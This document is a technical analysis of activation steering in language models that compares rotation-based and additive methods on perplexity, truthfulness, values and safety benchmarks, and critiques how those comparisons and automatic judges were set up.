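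| Length multiplier | Score 0.1 | Score 0.3 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.9 | 1.09 | 2.13 | 27.6 | 585.8 |
| β = 1.0 | 1.08 | 1.96 | 19.2 | 453.1 |
| β = 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.85 | 14.2 | 354.6 |
| β = 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.78 | 11.2 | 281.6 |

The 70B model's perplexity ratios raise the overall averages, but the benefit of extra length doesn't depend on them. If each of the seven models counts equally, the other six had an average perplexity ratio of about 102 with strict rotation at 0.7 and about 50 with β = 1.2, a twofold reduction, compared with 1.6-fold in the 70B model.

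### Why could a longer activation do less damage?

The table compares the ways of reaching a score of 0.7 for an activation of length 10 that starts at right angles to the concept direction. In this example, the next block adds an update of length 5.

| Edit | Total length | Part along the concept | Remainder | Update relative to remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| Strict rotation | 10 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 70% |
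| Scaled rotation, β = 1.2 | 12 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 58% |
| Matched addition | 14.0 | 9.8 | 10 | 50% |

Scaling by 1.2 brings the remainder back from 71 to 86 percent of its original size, and matched addition never shrinks it.

All three edits produce activations with the same direction but different lengths, so the next block receives the same normalized input. The damage they cause can differ only once the model adds updates to those activations. Some of the damage may come from the shared direction, and changing the length cannot remove that part at the next block's input.

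As shown earlier, multiplying an activation's length by β has the same effect as dividing every later update to it by β. Scaling by 1.2 therefore reduces later updates to 83 percent of their strength, and matched addition reduces them to 71 percent in this example. The experiment thus shows that weaker later updates lead to better predictions after a strong turn, but it does not show why.

The updates could be too large for what remains of the original content. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge point out that normalization prevents a layer from adjusting its output to the length of each token's activation, so the layer can learn only an output size that suits tokens on average. After strict rotation, the activation's total length is normal, but less of that length comes from the original content, so an ordinary update overwrites more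 of the context than usual.

Alternatively, later layers may add unhelpful updates because a strongly turned activation is an unusual input. A longer activation would limit the harm because those updates would be smaller relative to it.

The results at a score of 0.3 weakly support the idea of faulty updates. At that score, the β needed to restore the remainder to its original size is at most 1.05. Yet β = 1.2 had the lowest perplexity most often, which suggests that weakening the updates further still helped. Any extra benefit was small, though, because the average ratios for β = 1.1 and 1.2 were the same to two decimal places.

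Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that if a strongly steered activation has to keep its original length, the concept uses up much of that length and leaves less room for the information the model needs to write coherently. A longer activation would have room for both. In the blog post, they call this explanation "one possible interpretation".

Taken literally, the hypothesis conflicts with normalization, because the next block shrinks the longer activation to the standard length and so receives the same mixture of concept and context. It works better as the claim that later layers have more difficulty overwriting a larger remainder, which is very close to the explanation based on oversized updates. None of these explanations has direct experimental support.

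An experiment could test whether the extra damage from strict rotation comes from faulty later updates or from normal updates that are too large for the shrunken remainder. It would replace the later updates at each steered token with updates from an unsteered run. Most of the extra damage should disappear if faulty updates cause it, but much of it should persist if normal updates are simply too large.

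The size of later updates also varies with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured them in Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems. The layers' outputs dropped sharply relative to the residual stream around the middle of the model, stayed small, and grew again in the last few layers. Layers in the second half mostly adjusted the prediction of the next token and had little effect on how the model processed later tokens.

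By layer 60, the steered activation has already passed through most of the larger updates. Keeping or changing its length could matter more if the steering happened earlier, because the remaining layers would add more to the activation. The last few layers are the most likely source of the differences that Aparin and Gaintseva measured in this model, but this is an inference from unsteered runs.

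### Other sources of damage

The changes in an activation's length and angle do not fully determine how much damage steering does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three features together in Qwen3 1.7B and compared the results with adding random vectors. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. Both interventions made activations about 1.5 times as long and gave them a cosine of about 0.64 with the originals.

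Suppressing the three features produced placeholder text, such as recipes with the ingredients missing, in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random vectors. The random vectors caused a different kind of damage, reducing the variety of words in the text by about a third. Limits on angle and length that are safe for one concept may therefore be unsafe for another.

The same experiments showed a weakness in common tests of fluency. Checks for loops and abnormal length found no degenerate text in some settings where the variety of words had dropped to a third of normal. Perplexity on Wikipedia passages avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure the model's own writing.

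Steering can also redirect attention. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) added steering vectors to attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a token attends to. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80 percent of the attention. Stronger steering moved more attention away from these tokens. Removing only the parts of the steering vector that caused this shift reduced the loss of general ability to between a fifth and a seventh of its original size, while keeping over 95 percent of the steering effect.

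That is good evidence for the role of attention in query steering. The result may not apply to edits to the residual stream, which change queries, keys, values and MLP inputs at once. The result also cannot explain the first difference between strict rotation and matched addition, because the next attention block receives identical inputs from both. Attention could only amplify the difference in later blocks.

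A more general explanation is that strong steering pushes activations outside the region that the model learned to handle. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Steering Works*, using pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. They measured the model's preference between the two answers, and used the combined probability it gave them as a measure of coherence. As they steered Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B more strongly, preference for the concept rose roughly linearly and then levelled off. Coherence was highest near zero strength and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction.

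Xu and colleagues fitted these curves well with a formula in which coherence falls as activations leave the familiar region. But they assumed that this region exists and affects coherence, so the good fit does not identify the cause. The matched comparison also rules out the simplest version of the idea, that damage depends only on how far steering moves an activation. Strict rotation does more damage than matched addition, even though it moves the activation less. To bring a perpendicular activation to a cosine of 0.7 with the steering direction, strict rotation moves it by 76 percent of its length and matched addition by 98 percent.

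### Setting the angle and the length separately

Aparin and Gaintseva recommend replacing the single coefficient with two settings, one for the angle and one for the length. Their results support this, although the angle matters much more than the length. At the original length, lowering the target score from 0.7 to 0.5 cut the average perplexity ratio 19-fold and nearly doubled the improvement on the tasks. Lengthening the activation by 20 percent while keeping the target score at 0.7 cut the ratio 1.8-fold.

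It therefore makes sense to choose the angle first. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a similar procedure for ordinary addition. They would first find the strength at which predictions collapse onto a few tokens or stop depending on the prompt, and exclude all higher strengths. From the remaining strengths, they would choose the one that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. They also prove that, in their simplified model, the increase in log perplexity is proportional to the square of the coefficient when steering is weak, so halving a small coefficient would cut the increase to about a quarter.

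Suppose the limit is a doubling of perplexity. On average across the seven models, a score of 0.3 stays below this limit at every length tested, and a score of 0.5 always exceeds it. In Llama 3.1 70B, whether a score of 0.3 stays below the limit depends on the length. The perplexity ratio is 2.13 with β = 0.9, just under 2 with strict rotation, and 1.78 with β = 1.2.

These numbers are only a starting point for choosing settings. The study steered one layer per model, used one random seed, two data splits and one method for computing the concept direction, and covered only truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Its MMLU test had 300 questions, which gives a score near 50 percent a standard error of about 3 points, so the test can detect only fairly large losses.

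The range of lengths tested was also narrow. At scores of 0.5 and 0.7, the longest activations had the lowest perplexity, so the best value of β may be greater than 1.2. At 0.7, matched addition makes a perpendicular activation 1.4 times as long, which is beyond this range. Aparin and Gaintseva give no rule for choosing β in a new model, layer or task. At a score of 0.1, the original length is a reasonable default. At scores of 0.5 or more, it makes sense to test longer activations too, and to check the steered model's generated text as well as its perplexity on Wikipedia.

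## Does the advantage of rotation hold up in other tests?

Rotation did best in the papers that introduced it. In later studies that compared it with addition, its lead was usually smaller and disappeared on one task. The results depend a lot on how the strength of each method was set and how success was defined in each study.

### Steering toward human values

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) steered models toward 20 human values, such as achievement, tradition and tolerance. For each value, they took 200 questions, each with one answer that expressed the value and one that was neutral toward it. They used 90 percent of the questions to find directions and the rest to test how much more often the steered model chose the answer that expressed the value. They selected the layer by the same rule for every method and tuned each method's settings on validation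 data.

These are the gains over the unsteered base models, in percentage points:

| Method | How it changes the activation | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Adds the difference of means | +11.74 | +17.64 |
| Sparse Activation Steering | Adds a direction built from sparse-autoencoder features | +10.03 | +19.87 |
| ODESteer | Moves it in small steps along a learned flow | +9.70 | +6.60 |
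| Spherical Steering | Rotates it toward the difference of means | +9.38 | +17.57 |

CAA beat Spherical Steering by 2.4 points on Qwen and tied with it on Llama. The test set has about 400 questions, which gives each accuracy a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so the Qwen result isn't clear evidence that addition is better. But it is very different from the original TruthfulQA results, where Spherical Steering led CAA by 8 to 13 points on multiple-choice questions.

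Abootorabi and colleagues mainly asked whether the 20 steering directions form the circle that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. The rank correlation with Schwartz's circle was 0.46 for CAA and 0.40 for Spherical Steering on Qwen, and 0.50 and 0.49 on Llama. CAA also scored higher in all seven Qwen models that had results for both methods, though sometimes only slightly. Spherical Steering scored higher on both main models when the researchers favoured examples that expressed a single value. They represented each method by the average shift it causes, which they note may put rotation at a disadvantage.

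A choice between two ready-made answers can't reveal damage to fluency, so these results concern control only.

### Steering toward safe answers

A more favourable result for rotation comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*. Their method, CAM-Steer, defends models against harmful requests. It compares the activation at the last prompt token with averages of safe and unsafe examples in seven harm categories, and combines the categories' safety directions into one. It then rotates the activation by an angle θ that grows with the estimated risk. If u is the activation divided by its length r, and d is the part of the combined direction at right angles to u, scaled to length one, the edit is

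h′ = r(cos θ · u + sin θ · d)

To test the rotation itself, Wang and colleagues replaced it with three additive updates and kept everything else, including the layer, the token, d and θ:

- Plain addition: h + r sin θ · d
- Restored length: the same sum, rescaled to length r
- Matched displacement: h + 2r sin(θ/2) · d, which moves the activation as far in a straight line as the rotation does

The table gives the share of 1,400 harmful requests that each model handled safely, according to a judge model.

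| Update | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.4% | 72.4% | 94.4% |
| Rotation | 93.8% | 92.7% | 97.5% |
| Plain addition | 87.4% | 83.6% | 95.9% |
| Restored length | 88.0% | 85.9% | 96.6% |
| Matched displacement | 92.2% | 90.4% | 97.1% |

Plain addition lost up to 9.2 points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the spherical update is more effective. However, the updates turn the activation by different amounts. Plain addition turns it by arctan(sin θ), whether or not the length is then restored, and matched displacement turns it by arctan(2 sin(θ/2)).

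| Rotation angle θ | Turn by plain addition | Turn by matched displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 26.6° | 27.4° |
| 45° | 35.3° | 37.4° |
| 60° | 40.9° | 45.0° |
| 90° | 45.0° | 54.7° |
| 150° | 26.6° | 62.6° |

Plain addition can turn the activation by at most 45 degrees, and the turn gets smaller as θ rises past 90 degrees. On Qwen, the tuned maximum angle was 150 degrees for six of the seven categories. At that angle, plain addition turns the activation no further than it does at 30 degrees.

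The version with restored length is also a rotation, but by a smaller angle. Wang and colleagues take its low score as evidence that length alone doesn't explain rotation's advantage. That conclusion is fair, but the test compares a larger rotation with a smaller one, so it can't show that rotating works better than adding.

Plain addition and addition with the length restored point the activation in exactly the same direction, so they differ only in length. Restoring the length raised the safe share by 0.6 points on Qwen, 2.3 on Llama and 0.8 on Gemma. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but all three favour keeping the length. When rotation and addition displace the activation by the same amount, rotation's lead shrinks to between 0.4 and 2.4 points, and rotation still turns the activation further.

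The angles don't fully explain the results. On Llama, the maximum angles were between 22.5 and 45 degrees. In that range, plain addition and matched displacement rotate the activation by nearly the same angle, within about 2 degrees, yet their safe shares differ by 6.8 points. Either Llama's behaviour changes sharply over a small range of angles, or something else differed between the runs.

Rotation alone didn't guarantee a good result in this study. On Llama, two versions of ORBIT, which also rotates activations without changing their length, scored 77.2 and 78.8 percent, compared with 87.1 percent for CAA.

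### Matching the side effects

Two methods can also be compared at the same level of collateral damage. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measures this damage as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between steered and unsteered next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. The study covers truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. It tests whether the direction that best detects a concept also steers best, using a range of directions between a good detector and the difference of means.

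With addition, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best detector was, in all six combinations of model and concept. This was also true in four combinations when the experiment used a gated rotation modelled on Spherical Steering, at the same level of side effect. The comparison was impossible in the other two, sentiment in Llama and Qwen, because the gate stayed mostly closed.

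For truthfulness, the best intermediate direction had a larger advantage in steering strength over the difference of means under gated rotation than under addition. It steered the three models 1.73, 1.40 and 1.17 times as strongly under gated rotation, compared with 1.01, 1.10 and 1.07 times under addition. These ratios compare directions within each method, so they don't show that rotation steers better than addition.

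The paper also warns that the gate may have produced part of the change. For an intermediate direction in Llama, the gate's average value was 0.21 on neutral sentences and 0.43 on truthfulness questions, where 0 means closed and 1 means fully open. For the difference of means, the values were 0.57 and 0.64. Two directions with the same side effect on neutral text could therefore produce quite different amounts of steering on the questions. The study did not include an ungated rotation to check this.

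The gate also behaved as one would expect if a cosine of zero is not neutral. With the difference of means, its average value was 1.00 on both kinds of text in Gemma and 0.00 on both for sentiment in Llama, so in those cases it didn't distinguish between the two kinds.

### What would make a comparison fair?

Comparing methods at equal concept scores for every token isolates the effect of length, as in Aparin and Gaintseva's matched comparison. For someone choosing a method, a comparison at equal side effects is more useful, because it shows which method gives more control for the same damage. That comparison should include damage measured on the task itself, since a gate can respond differently to neutral text than to task text.

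Using the same settings for two steering methods doesn't make the comparison fair. Nguyen and colleagues varied the angle from 0 to 180 degrees for two rotation methods, and the coefficient in whole steps from −10 to 10 for addition. But the same angle can turn an activation much less in Angular Steering, because that method rotates within a fixed plane. Coefficients are even harder to compare, because activation lengths differ so much between models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, activations at the steered layer had lengths of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 would turn them by 45, 14 and 0.01 degrees respectively.

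A fair comparison also requires tuning each method equally thoroughly, on data kept apart from the test. Wang and colleagues tested CAM-Steer's additive variants with angles they had chosen for the rotation. Dang and Ngo made a similar choice when they compared their offset formula with the target-angle formula. Unequal tuning can also put rotation at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues found that Angular Steering gave weak control of sycophancy, but they searched only from −90 to 150 degrees, which leaves out a third of the circle. They attribute the weak control to the method itself, because it sends every activation to one angle regardless of the input, which may suit a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal better than a graded one.

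Comparisons should also steer the same layers and tokens, because the number of steered layers greatly affected Spherical Steering's results. CAM-Steer's ablation controls for this well, because every variant edits one token at one layer.

Finally, addition and rotation should each run with and without the same gate. As with the additive method described earlier, a gate can help without any rotation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* steered models by addition toward saying "I don't know" to factual questions. It compared steering every question with steering only those that a probe flagged, at strengths that cost the same number of correct answers. Among wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, the gated version produced more new abstentions:

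| Model | Steer every question | Steer flagged questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +24.9 points | +28.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +12.2 points | +25.2 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | +15.0 points | +17.4 points |

On Qwen, the gate doubled the benefit.

Gates also make a method look better on tests of general ability. CAM-Steer largely preserved performance on six such benchmarks, but it steered none of the inputs on Qwen, 3.8 percent on Llama and 16.2 percent on Gemma. The Qwen result is therefore not evidence of how rotation affects reasoning or knowledge.

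### When perplexity and automatic judges mislead

Repetitive text can have a perplexity close to the minimum of 1. If a model repeats one phrase and gives each next token a probability of 0.99, its perplexity is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Dang and Ngo treat a perplexity above 2.0 as a sign of collapse, so this text would not count as collapsed. Selective Steering never crossed that threshold, but with Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15 percent of the four-word runs in its output were repeats. The standard deviation across angles was 29 points, so the text must have been very repetitive at some angles.

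A check for one kind of damage can also miss others. Dang and Ngo measured the share of characters from the expected alphabet to detect drift into another language. With standard Angular Steering, Gemma 2 2B scored 100 percent on this check, although 82 percent of its text was repetition. In Qwen 2.5 3B, repetition was only 27 percent, but almost a quarter of the characters came from the wrong script.

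Automatic judges can mistake incoherent text for successful steering. In tests of refusal, Dang and Ngo scored the answers with two safety classifiers (HarmBench and PolyGuard), a language model judge, and a search for typical refusal phrases. When they rotated every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, PolyGuard labelled 98.1 percent of the answers harmful, compared with 30.8 percent for HarmBench and 8.7 percent for the language model judge. They inspected the answers and found that PolyGuard had flagged incoherent and repetitive text as unsafe.

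The most extreme case is standard Angular Steering in the two Gemma models, which stopped producing usable text and repeated themselves endlessly. PolyGuard still gave the method a success rate of 100 percent, and the phrase search found no refusals because the repeated text contained no apologies. HarmBench and the judge model both put the success rate at zero.

Tests that reward refusal have the opposite weakness, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. CAA scored 87.1 percent on Llama in the CAM-Steer study, but this looks less impressive given that it scored 85.0 percent on safe prompts that merely sound dangerous, compared with 96.0 percent for CAM-Steer.

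Perplexity is still useful beside a count of repetitions, a test on harmless prompts and some reading of the output by a person.

### Which advantages remain?

Selective Steering's lead over adaptive Angular Steering in small models holds up, since it scored higher with both HarmBench and the judge model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the two methods tied with HarmBench, and the adaptive version scored almost 6 points higher with the judge model. Both methods rotate activations without changing their length, so neither result shows whether rotation works better than addition.

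Rotation's best-supported advantage over addition is Spherical Steering's higher multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA. This advantage persisted on Qwen without the gate, but the comparison did not match the size of the turns, and the advantage did not carry over to tests of human values. CAM-Steer's lead over addition of up to 9.2 points mostly disappears when the additive update moves the activation equally far. The remaining lead, at most 2.4 points, could come from CAM-Steer's larger turn.

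Angles are said to be easier to tune than coefficients, and their fixed range does simplify the search, but the best angle can differ widely between models. CAM-Steer worked best with maximum angles of 22.5 to 45 degrees on Llama, 60 to 75 on Gemma and 120 to 150 on Qwen.

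## Is a sphere the right model of the space being steered?

The case for rotation rests on two claims. The first is that an activation's length can be separated from its direction, which is true of any nonzero vector. The second is that every direction on the sphere is an equally natural state for the model, so changing an activation's direction is safe as long as its length stays the same. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a model's activations could all have about the same length and still occupy only a small part of the sphere, as cities do on Earth's surface.

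Activations don't spread evenly over the sphere either. If they did, their mean would be close to zero, but Tuomi found that the mean activation in Phi-2 is at least a third as long as a typical activation.

### Turning the remainder at a fixed length and score

Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether length and concept score are enough to determine how well a steered model works. They first rotated each activation to a target score g, then turned its remainder v by a small angle δ toward another direction q, at right angles to both s and v:

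h′ = r(g s + √(1 − g²)(cos δ · v + sin δ · q))

If the concept direction is the north pole of a globe, ordinary rotation moves an activation along a meridian to a chosen latitude. Changing δ then moves the activation east or west along that latitude without changing its length or concept score.

They used angles δ of ±0.1 and ±0.2 radians (5.7 and 11.5 degrees). Two of the directions were random, two were principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and four were concept directions from other datasets. The table shows perplexity relative to δ = 0.

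| Direction q | δ = −0.2 | δ = −0.1 | δ = +0.1 | δ = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| Other datasets' concepts | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| High variance | 1.43 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.32 |
| All directions | 1.22 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.23 |

On average, turning the remainder by 11.5 degrees raised perplexity by more than a fifth. It also lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.2 to 1.4 points and task results by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

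The ranking of the directions is less certain. The sign of a random direction has no meaning, so the gap between 1.15 and 1.21 is a rough estimate of the noise. Only the high-variance directions stand out from that noise, and only at the larger angle.

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the great-circle arc is the right path for the model as well as the shortest one. Distance may explain part of the result, because every point off the arc is farther from the original activation. For an activation that starts at right angles to the concept and has a target score of 0.5, the total turn is 30 degrees on the arc and 31.9 degrees at δ = 0.2. But distance can't explain why high-variance directions did more damage, because the distance is the same for every q.

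The idea that damage comes from leaving the region of normal activations doesn't explain this either. In Xu and colleagues' model, quality falls slowly when steering runs parallel to that region and quickly when it cuts across it. Normal activations differ most along high-variance directions, so turning toward one should be safer than turning toward a random direction. Instead, it did more damage, perhaps because high-variance directions carry more of the information that the model uses. So an activation can cause errors by leaving the normal region or by moving to the wrong part of it, and both can happen even when its length is fixed.

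### Is the shortest arc the best path?

Nguyen and colleagues looked for a point with the same length and concept score as the end of the arc but less collateral damage, which they define as the average squared change in an activation's alignment with features other than the target. Since nobody can list all those features, they estimate the damage from a change by taking its dot product with many ordinary activations and averaging the squares. The estimate is therefore higher for changes along directions in which ordinary activations have large components.

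They prove that the arc ends at the best point if equal changes do equal damage in every direction. Otherwise, a less damaging point may lie elsewhere on the same latitude. Suppose the activation is (0, 0.8, 0.6), the concept direction is the first axis and the target score is 0.6. The arc ends at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). If a change along the second axis does nine times as much damage as an equal change along the third, the point (0.6, 0.73, 0.33) is better. It has the same length and score but does roughly half the damage outside the concept direction.

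The COAST method starts at the end of the arc and moves along the latitude to reduce this cost. In tests of refusal steering on four models, its average success rate differed from that of ordinary rotation by −0.7 to +2.1 points, and its average benchmark accuracy differed by at most about 0.3 points. Either the end of the arc was already close to the best point, or the cost doesn't measure what affects the model's behavior.

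The evidence for the cost is limited. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the cost's correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But stronger steering raises the cost and lowers accuracy, so a simple measure of distance might correlate with accuracy just as well.

### Moving toward a distribution of examples

Rotation toward s treats the concept as a single point on the sphere. Dalili and colleagues show that this gives the right direction if desired activations cluster around s and undesired ones are spread evenly over the sphere. Their method, Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering (COBRAS), uses individual examples instead of making these assumptions.

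COBRAS works with unit vectors and two operations in the tangent plane at the current activation. For unit vectors u and y separated by θ radians, the logarithmic map gives an arrow in the tangent plane at u that points toward y and has length θ:

log_u(y) = (θ/sin θ)(y − (u·y)u)

The exponential map does the reverse. It follows an arrow w from u along the sphere for a distance equal to the arrow's length:

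exp_u(w) = cos(‖w‖) u + sin(‖w‖) w/‖w‖

In the two-entry drawing, u = (0.6, 0.8) and s = (1, 0) are 0.927 radians apart. The logarithmic map at u sends s to the vector (0.74, −0.56), which has length 0.927. Moving that distance along the circle from u, in the vector's direction, leads to s. Moving a fraction t of the distance gives the slerp formula that You and colleagues use.

The "bridge" in the name is a Schrödinger bridge. It describes random paths that carry the undesired activations to the desired ones while differing as little as possible from undirected random motion on the sphere. COBRAS approximates it as follows:

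1. It gives every pair of undesired and desired examples a weight, larger for closer pairs, and adjusts the weights until each example within a group has the same total.
2. At the current activation, it computes an arrow toward every example. A weighted average of the arrows toward desired examples, minus one of the arrows toward undesired examples, gives the steering direction.
3. It takes a short step along the sphere in that direction and recomputes the direction, usually ten times.
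4. It restores the activation's original length.

The total distance is the angle to s multiplied by a strength setting T, an alignment coefficient and a support gate. The alignment coefficient is the same as p_unwanted in Spherical Steering, so activations that already point toward the concept move less. An activation at right angles to s has a coefficient of 0.5. With T = 0.65 and the gate fully open, it moves 0.65 × 0.5 × 90 ≈ 29 degrees, or 2.9 degrees per step.

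The gate weakens steering on prompts unlike the examples. At one setting, a prompt less typical than 85 percent of held-out prompts from the same task gets half the steering strength, and one less typical than all of them gets no steering.

Dalili and colleagues ran COBRAS on TruthfulQA without the support gate. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative. ODESteer also takes several small steps, but it moves activations in flat space and doesn't preserve their length.

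| Model | Unsteered | CAA | ODESteer | Spherical Steering | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 37.9 | 32.1 | 37.7 | 40.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.9 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 60.8 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.8 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 61.4 | 69.7 |

COBRAS beat Spherical Steering by 2.6 to 8.3 points. It also did better on helpfulness, as measured by a reward model, which scores the quality of answers. Answers from COBRAS outscored those of the unsteered model 51.9 to 59.7 percent of the time, compared with 43.6 to 52.3 percent for Spherical Steering. But ODESteer came within 1.2 points of COBRAS on TruthfulQA for Mistral and within 0.5 for Qwen, so small steps can work well without a sphere.

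Changing one part of COBRAS at a time shows where its gains come from. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, with the gate on unless stated otherwise. The steering used only TruthfulQA examples, so it used none from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Version | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| Full method | 63.6% | 49.5% | 61.6% |
| Flat geometry | 61.5% | 15.1% | 61.6% |
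| Equal weights for all examples | 62.9% | 49.7% | 61.6% |
| No alignment coefficient, same average step | 50.4% | 49.4% | 61.6% |
| No support gate | 67.6% | 0.6% | 44.4% |

Spherical geometry raised TruthfulQA scores by about 2 points, with a standard deviation of about 1 point across runs. Dalili and colleagues attribute the fall in GSM8K accuracy with flat geometry to the gate, which allowed much more steering on mathematics problems when it measured straight-line distances. If so, the fall is weaker evidence for the sphere than it appears.

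Replacing the bridge's weights with equal weights lowered performance by only 0.7 points, so those weights contributed little. The alignment coefficient mattered far more, even when the average step was the same size. When COBRAS and Spherical Steering used the same simpler gate, COBRAS's lead on Llama fell from 4.6 points to 1.9. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from deciding how far to move each activation and which prompts to steer.

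### Rotating after the gain

A rotation can also move an activation off the surface where a layer's inputs normally lie. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves that after RMSNorm applies its gain, activations lie on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the gain. When the gains are unequal, activations on the ellipsoid have different lengths, so a rotation, which preserves length, generally moves an activation off it.

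In the earlier example with a gain of (2, 1, 1, 1), the normalized activation was (3.46, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58), with length 3.61. Rotating its first two entries by 30 degrees gives (2.71, 2.23, −0.58, 0.58), which has the same length. Dividing by the gain gives (1.36, 2.23, −0.58, 0.58), with length 2.74. RMSNorm always produces a vector of length 2 before applying the gain, so no activation in the residual stream could have produced the rotated vector.

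LayerNorm also constrains its outputs, before the gain and bias, to the hyperplane of vectors whose entries average zero. Rotating an output toward a vector outside this hyperplane moves it off the hyperplane.

Angular Steering can move activations off the ellipsoid because it rotates their normalized copies after the gain. Rotation in the residual stream doesn't have this problem, because the next normalization returns the activation to the ellipsoid. Vu and Nguyen controlled refusal well in most models with Angular Steering, so leaving the ellipsoid doesn't prevent steering from working. Comparing the same rotation applied before the gain and after it would show whether leaving the ellipsoid does any harm.

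Staying on the right surface doesn't guarantee sensible output either. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains that a model's vocabulary scores lie on a high-dimensional ellipse because the model computes them from a normalized vector. Steering in the residual stream leaves the scores on this ellipse, even when the steering is strong enough to produce nonsense.

### Models with an enforced sphere and models without normalization

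Some researchers build the sphere into the model. *nGPT* (2024) describes a transformer that normalizes its activations and the vectors in its weight matrices to length one. Each layer's output moves the activation, and normalization returns it to the sphere. *Training nGPT* (2026) extends the design to hybrid models that combine transformer layers with Mamba-2, another way of processing sequences.

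Even in sphere-based models, exact motion along a great circle isn't necessarily the best choice. Zhang and colleagues got the lowest validation loss at 24 and 36 layers by instead adding the perpendicular part of each layer's output and rescaling the sum.

Lengthening an activation would also have different effects in these designs. In nGPT, the next normalization would remove the extra length. In the layers that Zhang and colleagues use, the extra length would persist because those layers preserve the activation's length. The angle of each turn depends on the length of the layer's output relative to the activation's, so an output of a given size would turn the lengthened activation less, as in an ordinary pre-norm model.

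Language models can also work without this kind of normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes how researchers removed it from four trained GPT-2 models. They changed one LayerNorm at a time to divide by a fixed average standard deviation instead of each token's own, and fine-tuned the model after each change. On filtered web text, the final models' perplexity was about 3 to 10 percent higher than the best comparison model's. On unfiltered text, the largest model failed badly on a very small number of passages.

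In these models, doubling an activation doubles its contribution to the next block's input, apart from fixed offsets, so the argument that length does not affect layers no longer applies. If adding a vector and rotating produced activations with the same direction but different lengths, even the next block would receive different inputs.

Activation lengths nevertheless became more uniform, both with and without a training term that encouraged equal lengths.

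Removing LayerNorm also disabled a few "confidence neurons" in the last MLP. In an ordinary GPT-2, these neurons can lengthen the activation along a direction that hardly affects which token scores highest. The final normalization then shrinks the activation's other components, which makes the prediction less certain. Lengthening the activation this way therefore also changes its direction. The model without LayerNorm was more confident, but the researchers suspect that losing these neurons was only part of the reason.

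Language models can therefore work with activations strictly constrained to a sphere or without this kind of normalization. The sphere results from a model's architecture and isn't required for representing language.

### Can a concept still be a single direction?

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction, and the dot product with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. This can also hold on a sphere, where the concept direction is a point on the surface, like the north pole, and activations with equal concept scores lie at the same latitude. Normalization is usually followed by a matrix multiplication, which consists of dot products. In Aparin and Gaintseva's probing tests, linear classifiers were almost as accurate on unit-length activations as on the originals.

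The sphere's curvature comes from normalization rather than from the concept. Suppose a concept is linear, and five activations have components of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 along s and the same remainder perpendicular to s, of length 1. They lie on a straight line at equal intervals. After normalization, they lie on an arc at 153, 135, 90, 45 and 27 degrees from s, and the intervals are no longer equal.

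Normalizing a straight line that doesn't pass through the sphere's centre gives an arc of a great circle, which is always less than half the circle and lies in a plane through the centre. If a concept's values form a closed loop or don't fit in such a plane, they can't come from normalizing a straight line.

For example, suppose a model placed the seven days of the week at equal intervals around a circle. Adding a vector for Wednesday would pull every day toward the same point. Moving every day forward by one would instead require a rotation of 360/7 ≈ 51 degrees in the plane of the circle, which an offset rotation in a fixed plane could do. This would be the right edit because the concept is circular, whether or not the model normalizes its activations.
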